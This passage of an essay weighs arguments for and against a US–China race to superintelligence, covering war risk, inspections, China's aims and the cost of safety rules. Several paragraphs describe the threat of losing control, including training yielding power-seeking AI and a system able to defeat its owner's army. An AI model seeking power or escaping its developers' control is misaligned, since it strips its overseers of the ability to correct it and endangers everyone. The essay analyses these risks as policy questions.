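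A rival that understood what was coming would see an American project as a threat to its survival. It might attack the data centres, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this:

- The rival doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- The United States keeps the project secret, which would be hard with so much construction, electricity and staff.
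- The rival expects to win. But then the race is close, and nobody has time to spare for safety.

Spying creates another problem. If the rival can steal the leader's work, the lead disappears. If it can't, it has more reason to attack.

Loss of control would be especially dangerous because an AI that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's army. Losing control would also be more likely, because a decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve very quickly, leaving little time to find new ways of controlling it.

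If the United States did keep control of its AI, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreigners. That would make a coup much easier, so the race could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

This reply is strong against anyone who wants to race for a decisive advantage, but much weaker against a government that wants profits or a modest military edge. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

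The step about war is the weakest. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, and they point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A government might believe in AI enough to spend heavily on it, but not enough to risk nuclear retaliation.

Rendall and colleagues make a broader case against racing, based on the dangers of being overtaken, of war and of loss of control. At most one country can win a race, and it might not be the one that started it. If the United States provoked China into a much greater effort, the United States could lose a race that it might have avoided.

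War could start by accident. Governments might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons to react faster, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Secret hacking might also leave a country's forces weaker than its leaders knew, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan and its chip factories.

The danger of losing control comes partly from how developers train AI. They reward a system for doing what they want, but they can't be sure what goals it learns. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Finding and fixing such problems takes time, and a race leaves developers less of it. If many teams can build superintelligence, the least careful one may decide the outcome for everyone. A 2020 study counted 72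 projects in 37 countries aiming at AGI, and the people behind several of them dismissed safety concerns. Such projects would also complicate an agreement between the two superpowers, although few of them could afford to build a frontier model today.

### Inspection, and time for safety

Supporters of racing reply that nobody can tell whether China is holding back. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which warned that if the United States alone stopped, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan to reach superintelligence by investing more than $53 billion.

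Katzke and Futerman give an example in which distrust justifies racing. The United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and considers that outcome as bad as losing control, so it builds. To change the United States' decision, an agreement would have to cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent.

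Inspections could help with that, but inspectors have to see enough to know that a country is keeping its promise without learning its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman take this trade-off from research on arms control. It is especially hard to manage when a technology's civilian and military uses are widespread and look alike, as with AI in general. They think it would be easier to manage for superintelligence, because a project would need huge data centres that satellites could spot.

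Their argument seems weaker now than when they made it in 2024. A satellite can't show whether a data centre is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions, and companies build enormous data centres for both purposes. Auditors, whistleblowers and chips that monitor their own use might reveal the difference. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available computers. If they are right, compliance with an agreement will get harder to check the longer governments wait.

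The other reply is that being ahead gives the leader time to work on safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this. When every team knows every other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, the hostility between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2. Doubling its lead to 0.4 would double its safety level, but so would halving e to 0.5.

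The leader might not use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration talks about global AI dominance but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. They also doubt that the United States could use its lead to get an international safety agreement, as Aschenbrenner proposes. China would have to let the United States finish first, then either accept American terms or be defeated without the United States suffering more losses than it was willing to accept.

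A country can take some safety measures without trusting its rival. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accident on either side would have threatened both. Rendall and colleagues want governments to share methods for controlling AI for the same reason. But some of these methods might also make AI more capable, so governments would have to choose carefully what to share.

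### What China is racing for

If China is not trying to build superintelligence first, the case for an American race is much weaker. The Chinese government's plans are mostly about adopting AI. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the five-year plan released in March mentions AI 52 times, and that the government aims to use AI across 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. By contrast, VandeHei describes America as obsessed with building superior AI faster.

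In December, *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua, gave an official figure of more than 80 per cent for AI's "penetration rate" in key industries. The article doesn't define this rate, so the figure is hard to interpret and may count a factory that uses AI for one small task. But the projects the article describes, in mines, farms, factories and warehouses, are clearly about putting AI to use. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as racing "along other axes of progress", partly because of constraints on the industry.

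The blogger Scott Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follower" in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten). By his account, China accepts that American models will be better for about a decade while it develops its own chips. Meanwhile, it tries to get more out of slightly worse models by using them in robots, drones and factories. Alexander thinks China's leaders would be far more alarmed about being behind if they believed in superintelligence. His account comes mostly from personal conversations and dates from 2025.

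Chinese officials have since discussed the dangers more openly, but have not concluded that they should slow down. In September, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that policymakers mostly saw AI as powerful but governable. Thorbecke (2026) notes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that the government's safety framework includes a warning about a "self-accelerating trend" in AI. But Beijing has also dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. The security dilemma applies here too, because China sees a proposal meant to make both sides safer as a threat.

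In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop its own goals during an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the *Qiushi* article doesn't call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Four days later, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short account of the meeting adds few details.

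Chinese companies sound more ambitious than their government. Besides Alibaba's plan, jacquesthibs reports that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". In jacquesthibs's view, these companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Official media also pay attention to the frontier. In August, China Daily's *Chinese AI strengthening economic resilience* (2026) said that the six-to-twelve-month gap with American models had largely closed. That boast is hard to reconcile with the idea that China only wants useful applications.

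On balance, the Chinese government seems to be racing to use AI, while some Chinese companies want to reach the frontier and perhaps go beyond it. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China isn't obviously racing to superintelligence, judging by what it says and does in public. A secret project is possible, although its size would make it hard to hide. China also has too few advanced chips for an all-out effort. That shortage may explain its restraint more than choice does, and its aims could change if it gets more chips.

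Even a follower with no interest in superintelligence could soon have one if it kept copying the leader. The United States therefore has a reason to protect its best models from theft and to seek an agreement that covers both countries. The risk of copying is a poor reason to build superintelligence faster, because doing so would give the follower a more dangerous system to copy at an earlier date.

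### What safety rules cost

In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, though the ban never became law. Its supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls this idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says that it makes sense only if three things are true:

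- Faster development produces a lasting lead.
- Rules slow development down substantially.
- The extra speed makes the country safer overall.

Abiri disputes all three. On whether leads last, he cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. This shows that leads don't last, but someone who thinks the race will end soon could answer that a short delay matters most when the lead is narrow.

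Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research behind this claim concerns environmental rules. One review he cites found that these usually have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. That makes it plausible that AI rules would also cost companies little, but regulating pollution is very different from regulating frontier models. Abiri also argues that without rules, hackers and terrorists would get dangerous abilities sooner, whichever country was ahead.

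Alexander estimated more directly how much regulation would slow AI companies. He looked at proposals in California, New York and Washington, which mostly require large AI companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He put the cost of such tests at about $25 million, roughly a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion needed to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that delays and extra complexity would bring the total to about 1 per cent. He allowed another 1 per cent for stricter rules later.

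At the time, Alexander reckoned that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, and that this was worth a lead of one to two years. If rules raised training costs by 2 per cent, the advantage would fall from 10 to about 9.8. Because each doubling of computing power is worth about the same amount of time, the loss can be converted into days:

- log(1.02) / log(10) = 0.0086, or 0.86 per cent of the lead
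- 0.86 per cent of one to two years is three to six days.

By comparison, Alexander cites an estimate that freely selling advanced chips to China would reduce the American advantage to about twofold. On the same scale, the US would lose 8 to 17 months. He finds it strange that some people who oppose safety rules in the name of beating China, such as Sacks, also favour selling it chips.

Alexander's figures are rough guesses. If the rules cost ten times as much as he thinks, the loss would be one to two months, which would matter a great deal with a lead of only three to seven months. Some rules also cause delays rather than expense. If the law required a month of testing before release, customers would get each model a month later even if the tests were cheap. The developer could still work on its next model in the meantime. The government's own security order in June kept Claude Fable 5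 off the market for 19 days, longer than the delay Alexander expects from all these safety rules.

Rules on how people use AI could be more costly. Alexander's example is a 2024 Colorado law. Schools, hospitals and employers that use AI to make decisions about people would have to assess it for discrimination every year, tell everyone affected and let them appeal. A small business might decide AI wasn't worth the trouble. Because adoption probably matters more to national income than having the best model, people who worry about competitiveness have more reason to look at rules like these than at tests for catastrophic risks. However, the law has its own purposes, and Alexander doesn't measure how much it would slow adoption.

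Some safety rules could help the United States stay ahead. California's law requires companies to disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and rules that let officials track chips would make smuggling harder. Safety rules might also prevent an accident that would lead to much stricter rules. China faces regulatory burdens too. Its planning agency told reporters that it would strengthen AI regulation between 2026 and 2030, according to Xinhua.

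A long pause is different, because the United States could lose most or all of its present lead if it stopped alone for six months. Alexander notes that most supporters of a pause want both countries to stop together, under a treaty that inspectors can enforce.
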